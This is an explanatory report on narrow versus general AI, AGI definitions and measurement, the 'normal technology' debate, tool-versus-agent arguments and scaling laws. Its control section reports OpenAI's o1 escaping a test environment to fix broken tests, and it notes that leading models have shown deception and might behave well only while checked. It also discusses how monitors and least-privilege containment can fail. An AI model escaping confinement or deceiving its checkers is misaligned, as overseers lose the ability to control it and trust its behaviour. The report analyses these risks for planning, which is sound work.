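# Narrow and General AI in Adoption Strategy and Timeline Forecasting

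## What narrow and general AI mean

People usually sort artificial intelligence into narrow and general AI. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising speech. A general system would cover the range of intellectual work that people do. The distinction matters to hospitals, companies and governments because which systems they should adopt, and how far they should reorganise around them, depends partly on whether today's AI is a set of tools or an early version of something much broader. Forecasters also need the distinction, because an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive is only as clear as the definition behind it.

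The term AGI dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in an article about military technologies. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Its meaning has since changed. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Some researchers would give up AGI as a goal altogether, as the title of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*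 (2025) urges, but the term is common in company plans and forecasts.

### Three categories instead of two

"Narrow" and "general" are too few categories for the systems now in use, so this report uses three terms. A *task-specific system* is one built and tested for one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading mammograms. A *general-purpose model* is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task on request, whether or not it matches people at all of them. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. *AGI* is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though authors differ on how much counts as "most" and which people to compare it with.

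General-purpose models cause most of the confusion because they can handle a wide range of tasks but may still fall short of people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks breadth is enough for AGI, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it was already here. As he explained to Musser, a language model trains only to predict the next word of a text, but doing that well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. A model that has acquired both can respond to an open-ended set of requests. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. These views hardly conflict, since Agüera y Arcas is describing what the model can do and Bach is describing how it learns.

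A stricter test is whether an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?*, when Claude Opus 4.6 was current, that AI clearly failed this test. He also rejected the common reply that AI already has the raw intelligence and lacks only "scaffolding", the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent able to work by itself. Some of the gaps looked to him like gaps in skill, and he counted scaffolding that nobody has built yet as part of what is missing.

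The choice of label can affect budgets. The consultancy Forrester told clients in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra had reached "competent AGI" and that this should change their next planning meeting. Forrester's definition of that stage requires effectiveness within a specific domain and under close supervision, so some task-specific systems would meet it. A hospital that rewrote its plans because AGI had arrived in this sense would be responding to the label, because the model itself would not have changed.

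### Range, level and autonomy

The word "general" is confusing partly because it combines three properties: the range of tasks a system can do, how well it does them, and its autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person directing it. OpenAI's charter includes all three in its definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Performance level, range of tasks and autonomy can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a tiny range of tasks, while the first large language models performed poorly across a wide range. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have a great deal of autonomy, yet *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) would still class it as narrow. A general-purpose model that summarises documents when a clerk asks has a wide range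 and almost no autonomy.

Range and level are mostly properties of the system, but autonomy depends largely on whoever deploys it, so Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind give autonomy its own scale. At the lowest step, a person does everything without AI. Next, the AI is a tool for mundane sub-tasks, then a consultant that does substantial work when a person calls on it, then an equal collaborator. Above that, the AI leads and a person guides it, and at the top it acts as a fully autonomous agent. Better systems make the higher steps feasible but not necessarily wise, so an institution that owned an AGI could still choose to use it as a consultant.

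### Four cases on the "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris and colleagues classify AI in a grid, with levels of performance as rows and range as columns. The two columns are narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The table below gives their thresholds and some of their examples. The placements of the mammogram reader and Astra are inferences from their rules.

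| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Mammogram reader on a par with the median radiologist | GPT-6 Astra, arguably; AGI on many definitions |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Mammogram reader better than nine radiologists in ten | Hypothetical AGI |
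| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structure) | Artificial superintelligence |

A system's rating depends heavily on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues measure percentiles among adults who have the skill in question, so the mammogram reader is ranked against radiologists. Against the general public, almost any usable reader would be rated a virtuoso. Morris and colleagues also warn that a system can perform a level lower in practice. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

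AlphaFold is easy to classify as narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that one task. It would still be narrow however much it improved at predicting protein structure.

A current chat and agent model is much harder to place. The general rating is a minimum over most cognitive tasks, so a model can be superhuman at several things and still rate low. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "competent" at short essays and simple code but only "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics. The mathematics rating is out of date. OpenAI reports on its page *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar puzzles. "Competent" is a fair rating for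 much of the work people do on a computer. A firmer rating would need an agreed list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not supply. They also declined to set the share of tasks a model must pass, though they expected it to be very high but below 100%.

The grid shows why people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use corresponds to the emerging row. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits the competent row, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits the virtuoso row. Brockman's remark about Astra and a sceptic's denial may refer to different rows.

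Critics have found two weaknesses in the scheme. First, it allows only two degrees of generality, and a system that handles thirty tasks fits neither well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose graded levels of generality, five according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Second, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them, which also builds models that the levels apply to.

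### Jaggedness

A model is hard to place in one row on the grid because of *jaggedness*, which means that a system is expert at some tasks and weak at others that seem easier to people. The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to a note in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026).

People's abilities are uneven too, but Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that AI's unevenness is awkward because it is local and opaque. A small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one, and users have trouble predicting when. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI help made management consultants substantially better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. A model can therefore have excellent average performance and still be hard to use well, because its users do not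 know where it will fail.

No one yet has a good general account of why AI models' gaps in ability fall where they do. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studied this question using an artificial task whose structure the experimenters knew completely. A network needed an intermediate sum to predict the next item in a sequence. It learned that sum unevenly, which explained some, but not all, of its prediction failures. Researchers rarely know the intermediate quantities in a large commercial model, so they can map its uneven abilities more easily than they can explain them.

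### Measuring generality with tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on ability tests and that underlies most modern IQ tests. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

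| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks are simple for a person. The memory storage tasks, for example, include recalling the gist of a story after a delay and applying a user's correction in later conversations without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, although it received full marks in mathematics.

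A single total conceals that gap, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points for it, even if it could retain nothing from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) turns a similar worry into arithmetic. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

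M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here each s is a domain score between 0 and 1. At p = 1 this is the usual mean, so strength in mathematics makes up for weakness in memory. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for GPT-5 because one of its ten scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of p gives GPT-5 about 24%. This is lower than the 57% calculated from the same test results entirely because of a different assumption about how far strengths can compensate for gaps.

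Newer models have superseded both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only those two in August 2026. The 57% score dates from October 2025 and does not show how Astra would perform. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that they measure human-level ability, not economic value, and that the score does not directly predict automation. An adopter can use the profile to decide what kind of weakness to test for, but not to estimate how much a model will save.

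In Google DeepMind's follow-up to the grid, Burnell and colleagues take a related approach. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and propose giving the same held-out tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty but no overall score, since that could hide a weak faculty. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they say several faculties lack good tests. Their baseline is also lower than the one Morris and colleagues use. A model that writes contracts better than most people who finished school but worse than most lawyers could meet Burnell's standard and fail Morris's.

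They would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. This makes the results more realistic but harder to interpret. For example, a model that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown that it can search, not that it can remember the date. They also don't regard any cognitive profile as a substitute for trying a system on the workflow where it will operate.

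### Narrowness as the human work each new use needs

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, instead measures how narrow a system is by how much people must adapt it for each new use. It counts hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses by hand because the system does not derive them from the data. Kriuk distinguishes coverage (how many tasks a system handles), autonomy of adaptation (whether it can take on a new task without a person retuning it) and structural adaptation (whether it can change its own design to suit the problem). He grants that large models have succeeded on coverage. He thinks the human work of adaptation has only moved elsewhere, since people still write the prompts, fine-tune the model on examples and decide which documents it should retrieve. He calls what scale has produced so far "broader narrow intelligence".

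The demand for structural adaptation is the least persuasive part of Kriuk's account. He complains that a large language model does not become a decision tree when a problem suits one better. If the model's answers are as good, users have little reason to mind, and Morris and colleagues deliberately leave mechanism out of their definition. Kriuk also counts the growing number of people needed to build and run a frontier model as evidence of dependence. But much of that work is done once and serves every later use, while narrowness in his own sense concerns the extra work needed for the next use.

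That extra work is still worth measuring because the adopter pays for it. Suppose a hospital buys one general-purpose model for discharge letters, billing codes and triage, and each department then spends six months writing prompts, connecting the model to records and checking its safety. The model has a wide range on the grid, but its effect on the hospital's budget is more like that of three task-specific systems from one supplier.

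### Capability, deployment and social change

Claims about the future of AI can also concern different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that developed the system. Deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products and workflows. Social change begins when the capability has large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects.

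"AGI by 2030" and "no large labour effect before 2045" can both be true. If a developer has a system in late 2029 that matches skilled people at most cognitive work, the first forecast has come true, even if nobody outside the company can use the system. Regulation or the developer's own strategy may delay its release. Customers then have to connect it to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise jobs around it. If this takes most sectors until the early 2040s, employment statistics might show no large effect before 2045. That fifteen-year gap would be shorter than the one for electricity in American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption.

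Electricity may be a poor guide to the length of the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that software spreads over existing networks, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, and that a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. The two forecasts could both be true, though neither is necessarily likely.

Under some definitions of AGI, a forecast that it will arrive by 2030 is incompatible with a forecast of a quiet labour market until 2045. Some forecasters replace the term AGI with "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Anyone who defines AGI this way cannot hold both forecasts, because the effect is part of the definition. Survey answers also shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. AI can affect labour before AGI arrives, since general-purpose models and task-specific systems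 can displace or create work without matching people at every kind of task.

The stage that matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is in wide use. They think labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects. A hospital choosing software usually needs to know when a system will work in its own wards, and it can't learn that from a forecast of when AGI will first exist in a laboratory.

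## The case for treating AI as a set of tools

On the tools view, AI is a set of means that people direct toward particular ends. Supporters often combine a description (present AI is a tool), a prediction (it will stay one for the foreseeable future) and a prescription (people should build and treat it as one).

The prediction that AI will stay a tool can only be right if AI is a tool now. The prescription that AI should be kept a tool requires neither claim to be true, because an institution can give a system less autonomy than the system could handle. Someone who expects AI to escape human direction within a few years has more reason to insist on keeping it a tool than someone who thinks it never will. But the prescription assumes that AI can remain a tool while companies and armies compete, which critics dispute.

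The word "tool" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a tool only supplies information, as a route planner does, and a person takes every action. In the broad sense, a tool may act, as long as people can still direct, correct and stop it. A coding agent that edits files unattended for an hour is not a tool in the narrow sense but may be one in the broad sense. Developers now sell many such agents, so describing AI as a set of tools is defensible only in the broad sense.

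### Why better methods may change the economy slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make all three claims in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that its effects may be enormous but will take decades and will pass through institutions that people control. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it.

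The essay's argument begins by splitting AI progress into methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also divides adoption into what individuals must learn and how organisations and laws must change. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
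|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make models more capable | Large language models | Computing costs; crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliability where errors are costly; unwritten knowledge |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals creating simple apps | Habits and learning curves |
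| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and ways of working change | Extreme personalisation | The need for many parties to act together |

Better methods make some applications easier to build. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" on which each rung lets a programmer cover more tasks with the same effort. Machine learning, for instance, let programmers supply training examples instead of writing rules by hand. Large language models then made a translation app almost trivial to build. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed little more than a description of chess and a few hours of play against itself to beat any human.

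Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and that driving produced better data. But the process took more than twenty years, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving. A hospital that connects a model to its billing system faces a milder version of the problem, because staff have never written down much of what they know and the lessons from one hospital may not fit the next.

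If this account is right, a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument holds no matter how fast methods improve, so they were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 won them new supporters. In their guide, they told readers that neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view.

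*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that cautious hospitals matter less than doctors who consult a chatbot without asking anyone. It also argues that self-driving took decades, while teenagers learn to drive in a few months, because AI learned inefficiently from data, and that this could change.

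Their best example is the AI laboratory, which lacks many of the usual barriers to adoption. It faces little regulation, knows its own models well and can use them for research immediately. The example of the doctors is weaker, because a doctor can adopt AI by checking a treatment plan with a chatbot while the ward's staffing, records and liability rules stay the same. A car that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would also still have to satisfy regulators, though it would reach that point sooner.

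### Power and intelligence

Slow adoption would offer little safety if nobody could control the AI systems that eventually spread. Many arguments for that danger rely on a single scale of intelligence that includes humans, other species and future AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the scale ill-defined and think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better knowledge and tools.

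AI is one of those tools, so they compare an AI system with people who are themselves using AI. They accept that the human adds almost nothing in chess, where speed matters so much that it is best to defer to the machine, but they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated aids, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

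The AI Futures Project answers that intelligence is vague only in close cases. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and an AI could be that far ahead of people. This argument supports using the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show that such an AI is coming or that people using AI would fall far behind it.

The history of chess is a more serious problem for the comparison with AI-assisted people. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes competitions in which humans and computers played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. A human partner can evidently be valuable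 for years and then become a liability, so the fact that people add value to a task today is weak evidence that they always will.

### Control without a breakthrough

Public debate about controlling AI tends to focus on alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers or users intend, and on having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think both methods have a limited role. If a person must approve every action, they expect that the person will end up approving actions without really checking them, or that the method will lose out to faster, less safe alternatives.

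Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, while monitors watch for unusual behaviour. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure passes a threshold. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access that its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible. A hospital's scheduling agent, for instance, might see the clinic diary but no medical notes, and might stop automatically after fifty changes in an hour. These methods need no scientific breakthrough, but they do need people to run them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

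The argument is weakest in assuming that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot ignores traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its owners will shut it down long before it runs anything larger. This is convincing for a clumsy system, but less so for one that behaves well only while people are checking. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception.

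Containment can also fail. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The escape did little harm, but the environment was meant to confine the model. Least privilege works only if the software enforcing it can withstand a system that is good at finding ways around obstacles.

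The argument about slow economic change and the one about control share few premises, so an institution can accept the first and still doubt the second, as Narayanan and Kapoor's guide explicitly states. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor doubted that current systems were technically on track for general intelligence. He argued separately that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices. Rapid technical progress would undermine his doubt about the technology but not his argument about power.

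### The 2026 restatement

By November 2026 the argument rested much more on institutions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and explained its outlook with a two-by-two chart. The chart sorts views by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects.

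Kapoor and his co-authors place many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics high on the first axis and low on the second. They think both groups assume that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them, are low on the first axis and high on the second. Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves high on both.

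The restatement keeps its central claim from 2025, that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will. On safety, it still holds that alignment is one defence among many and that the most neglected is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage.

The main concession is that Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that AI research might be stuck on a few dominant ideas, and they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues now make measuring self-improvement one of their four research directions. According to a footnote in the 2025 guide, the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened.

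Kapoor and colleagues still see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The tests address the right question, but results for one generation of models go out of date quickly. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

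Kapoor and colleagues have also become more critical of institutions. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, but they also ask how to make the trials faster. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. These criticisms are in some tension with their account of safety, in which slow approval and layered checks help keep AI under control. A reform that removes a bottleneck therefore has to replace any protection the bottleneck provided.

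### Whether "normal" understates the effects

None of the restatement's four theses uses the word "normal", which had bothered even sympathetic readers. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, worried about the word but thought the 2025 essay described medicine well. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet it employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never used "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who see AI as unlike any earlier technology.

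A deeper objection is that the comparison with past technology fails even on Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when machines took over muscle work, people moved to brain work. If machines take over much of the brain work too, it is unclear what work people would move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify tasks and supervise AI. That works only if people remain better than AI at both, so their answer depends on a forecast about capability after all.

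*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 response, argues that the essay's logic has a gap, because effects that arrive gradually at first can still end up unprecedented. This is correct, and it limits what a planner can take from the essay. Gradual change would give a hospital time to retrain its staff, but the hospital could not use it to predict how many staff it will eventually need.

### Bender and Hanna on the term AGI

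Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, take a more radical position in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for different kinds of automation, including systems that classify images, recommend products, transcribe speech and generate text. They consider AGI an even worse term because it names no definite technology. Its promoters define it by comparison with human intelligence, which has no agreed measure, and attempts to rank people by a single measure have a history in eugenics. If they are right, a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 does not predict any specific development.

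Bender and Hanna prefer to ask what a system automates, what its inputs and outputs are, how it has been evaluated and who benefits. These are good questions for a buyer. A hospital that asked them would test a triage model on its own patients and decide who is responsible for a missed case, and it could do both without taking a position on AGI.

The best reply is that "AGI" has several meanings rather than none. The ten-domain test from Hendrycks and colleagues and the "Levels of AGI" grid both define it precisely enough for researchers to argue about particular scores. Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder describes generality without referring to human intelligence, and the effort each new task takes can keep falling whether or not anyone uses the term "AGI". Bender and Hanna give an institution good reason to keep the term out of its contracts and business cases, but little reason to expect AI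 to stay narrow.

### Many bounded services

The tools view also includes a design proposal, that developers could use many limited systems to meet the needs people hope AGI will meet. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a version in 2011 that he called "tool AI". In the passages Gwern quotes, Karnofsky compares a tool with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given their data. The tool then shows a user that action and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

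Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver into accepting that route. He believed AGI could work the same way and that people should expect this by default.

The display step is harder to make safe than it looks. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out the one drawback people would care about, and adds that users check less as they come to trust a system. A participant in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's idea, suggests choosing the answer separately from how to present it, so that the presentation is never a means of influencing the reader. But the same participant admits that the more precisely they distinguish tools from agents, the less confident they become that most powerful AI will be tools.

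*Tools want to become agents* raises a different worry. If someone asks a capable tool for the best plan within their resources, the answer may be to let the tool act, because the tool is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful one. The person can still refuse, but if the advice is good, refusing leaves them with a worse plan.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied the idea of bounded systems to a whole economy. It described many AI services, each with a limited task and limited resources, instead of one agent with broad goals. Some would develop and test new services. Together, the services could do as much as an AGI and improve just as quickly, although no single system would pursue long-term goals of its own.

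A world of AI services would not stop anyone from building an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that whoever knows how to build safe and general AI could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents. The post also quotes a disclaimer in which Drexler takes the importance of concerns about agents as given. His model is useful to a buyer choosing an architecture because it shows that high capability does not require one all-purpose agent. It cannot show that everyone will choose services.

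In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes using the law to close that gap. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow AI that is strong in one or two of these but prevent the combination of all three at or above the level of top human ability. His proposal would allow AlphaFold, as well as a general-purpose assistant under constant supervision.

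Aguirre proposes enforcing this with hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. More limited systems would get a safe harbour from that liability. He argues that the caps are feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two sides recommend almost opposite policies. Aguirre expects AGI within years if nobody intervenes. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control without drastic measures. They also think that restricting who may have powerful AI would concentrate power and make society less resilient. A government that wants AI to remain a tool would still have to choose between these policies, and the choice depends mostly on how likely it thinks uncontrollable AGI is.

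### Competition between tools and agents

All of these proposals depend on narrow tools being able to compete with agents. Gwern argues that the tools will lose, for an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If human work takes a share h of the original time, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

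S = 1 / [h + (1 − h)/k]

S cannot exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so a better algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

The incentive to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a discharge letter takes a doctor eighteen minutes to write and two to check. Skipping the check would save a tenth of the total time. Once AI writes the letter in seconds, skipping the check would save nearly all the time that remains.

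Gwern's technical argument is that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Such choices already help in medicine, where a trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop with far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Gwern also offers a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and then performs like a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It also compares only performance, while a hospital choosing a system also cares about accidents and liability.

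The market has moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them. Karnofsky's narrow version of the tools view has failed as a prediction about AI in general.

The broad version is easier to defend, because Amdahl's law applies only to human work that delays each decision. A monthly audit, an automatic circuit breaker or a limit on access adds little or no delay. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that a person who must approve everything will lose out, but they disagree with him about whether lighter forms of control can survive.

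Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that the market and regulators can discourage unsafe deployment. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, in large part because it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Their counterexample is social media, where companies competed to make recommendation algorithms more aggressive and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them.

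They suggest the difference is partly that people can trace a crash to the car's maker, while the harm from a news feed is hard to trace to anything. Hospitals will have both kinds of AI. If a surgical robot injures a patient, its supplier will lose business. But the supplier of a triage model that makes certain patients wait slightly too long may lose none, unless the hospital itself measures those patients' waiting times and outcomes.

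## The case for treating AI as a path to general capability

On the path view, present systems are stages toward general capability, and institutions should plan for them as such. A hospital that accepts this might still buy a triage model, but it would expect something much more capable to be on sale before the contract ran out. Supporters need not believe that today's models are nearly AGI. They do need to believe that the methods behind those models will keep working. Their argument has four premises:

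1. One training method gives a model skill at many tasks.
2. Performance rises predictably with computing power, data and better algorithms.
3. No known barrier stands between present systems and broad human-level work.
4. AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

The premise about AI research mostly affects the speed. Someone who rejected it and accepted the rest could still expect AGI, only later.

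### One training method for many tasks

Developers train a general-purpose model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage is what teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

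Pretraining is good evidence that AI is a path to general capability. A model built to read mammograms needs labelled mammograms, but a language model learns medicine, law and programming all from predicting text. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that better prediction has also come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

Reinforcement learning supports this case less well, because somebody has to supply tasks and a way to score the attempts. That is easy for code, which either passes its tests or fails them, but hard for a discharge plan whose quality shows only weeks later. The procedure is general, but people still have to build tasks and scoring rules for each field, which brings back some of the human work that Kriuk complains about.

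### Scaling laws

The evidence for predictable improvement starts with a quantity called *loss*. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

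A *scaling law* relates loss to the resources that went into training. In its simplest form,

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Early measurements on language models found b close to 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving it would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. Fuller versions of the formula add a constant for the loss due to the unpredictable part of human text, and the 11% then applies only to the rest of the loss.

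The law is useful because a developer can train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it. Sarma and colleagues consider this regularity one of the few inputs to AGI forecasting with real predictive value. Returns also diminish steeply, since each further 11% cut in loss costs ten times as much as the one before. Whether that is encouraging depends on how much useful ability each cut adds, and on whether researchers keep finding cheaper ways to get it.

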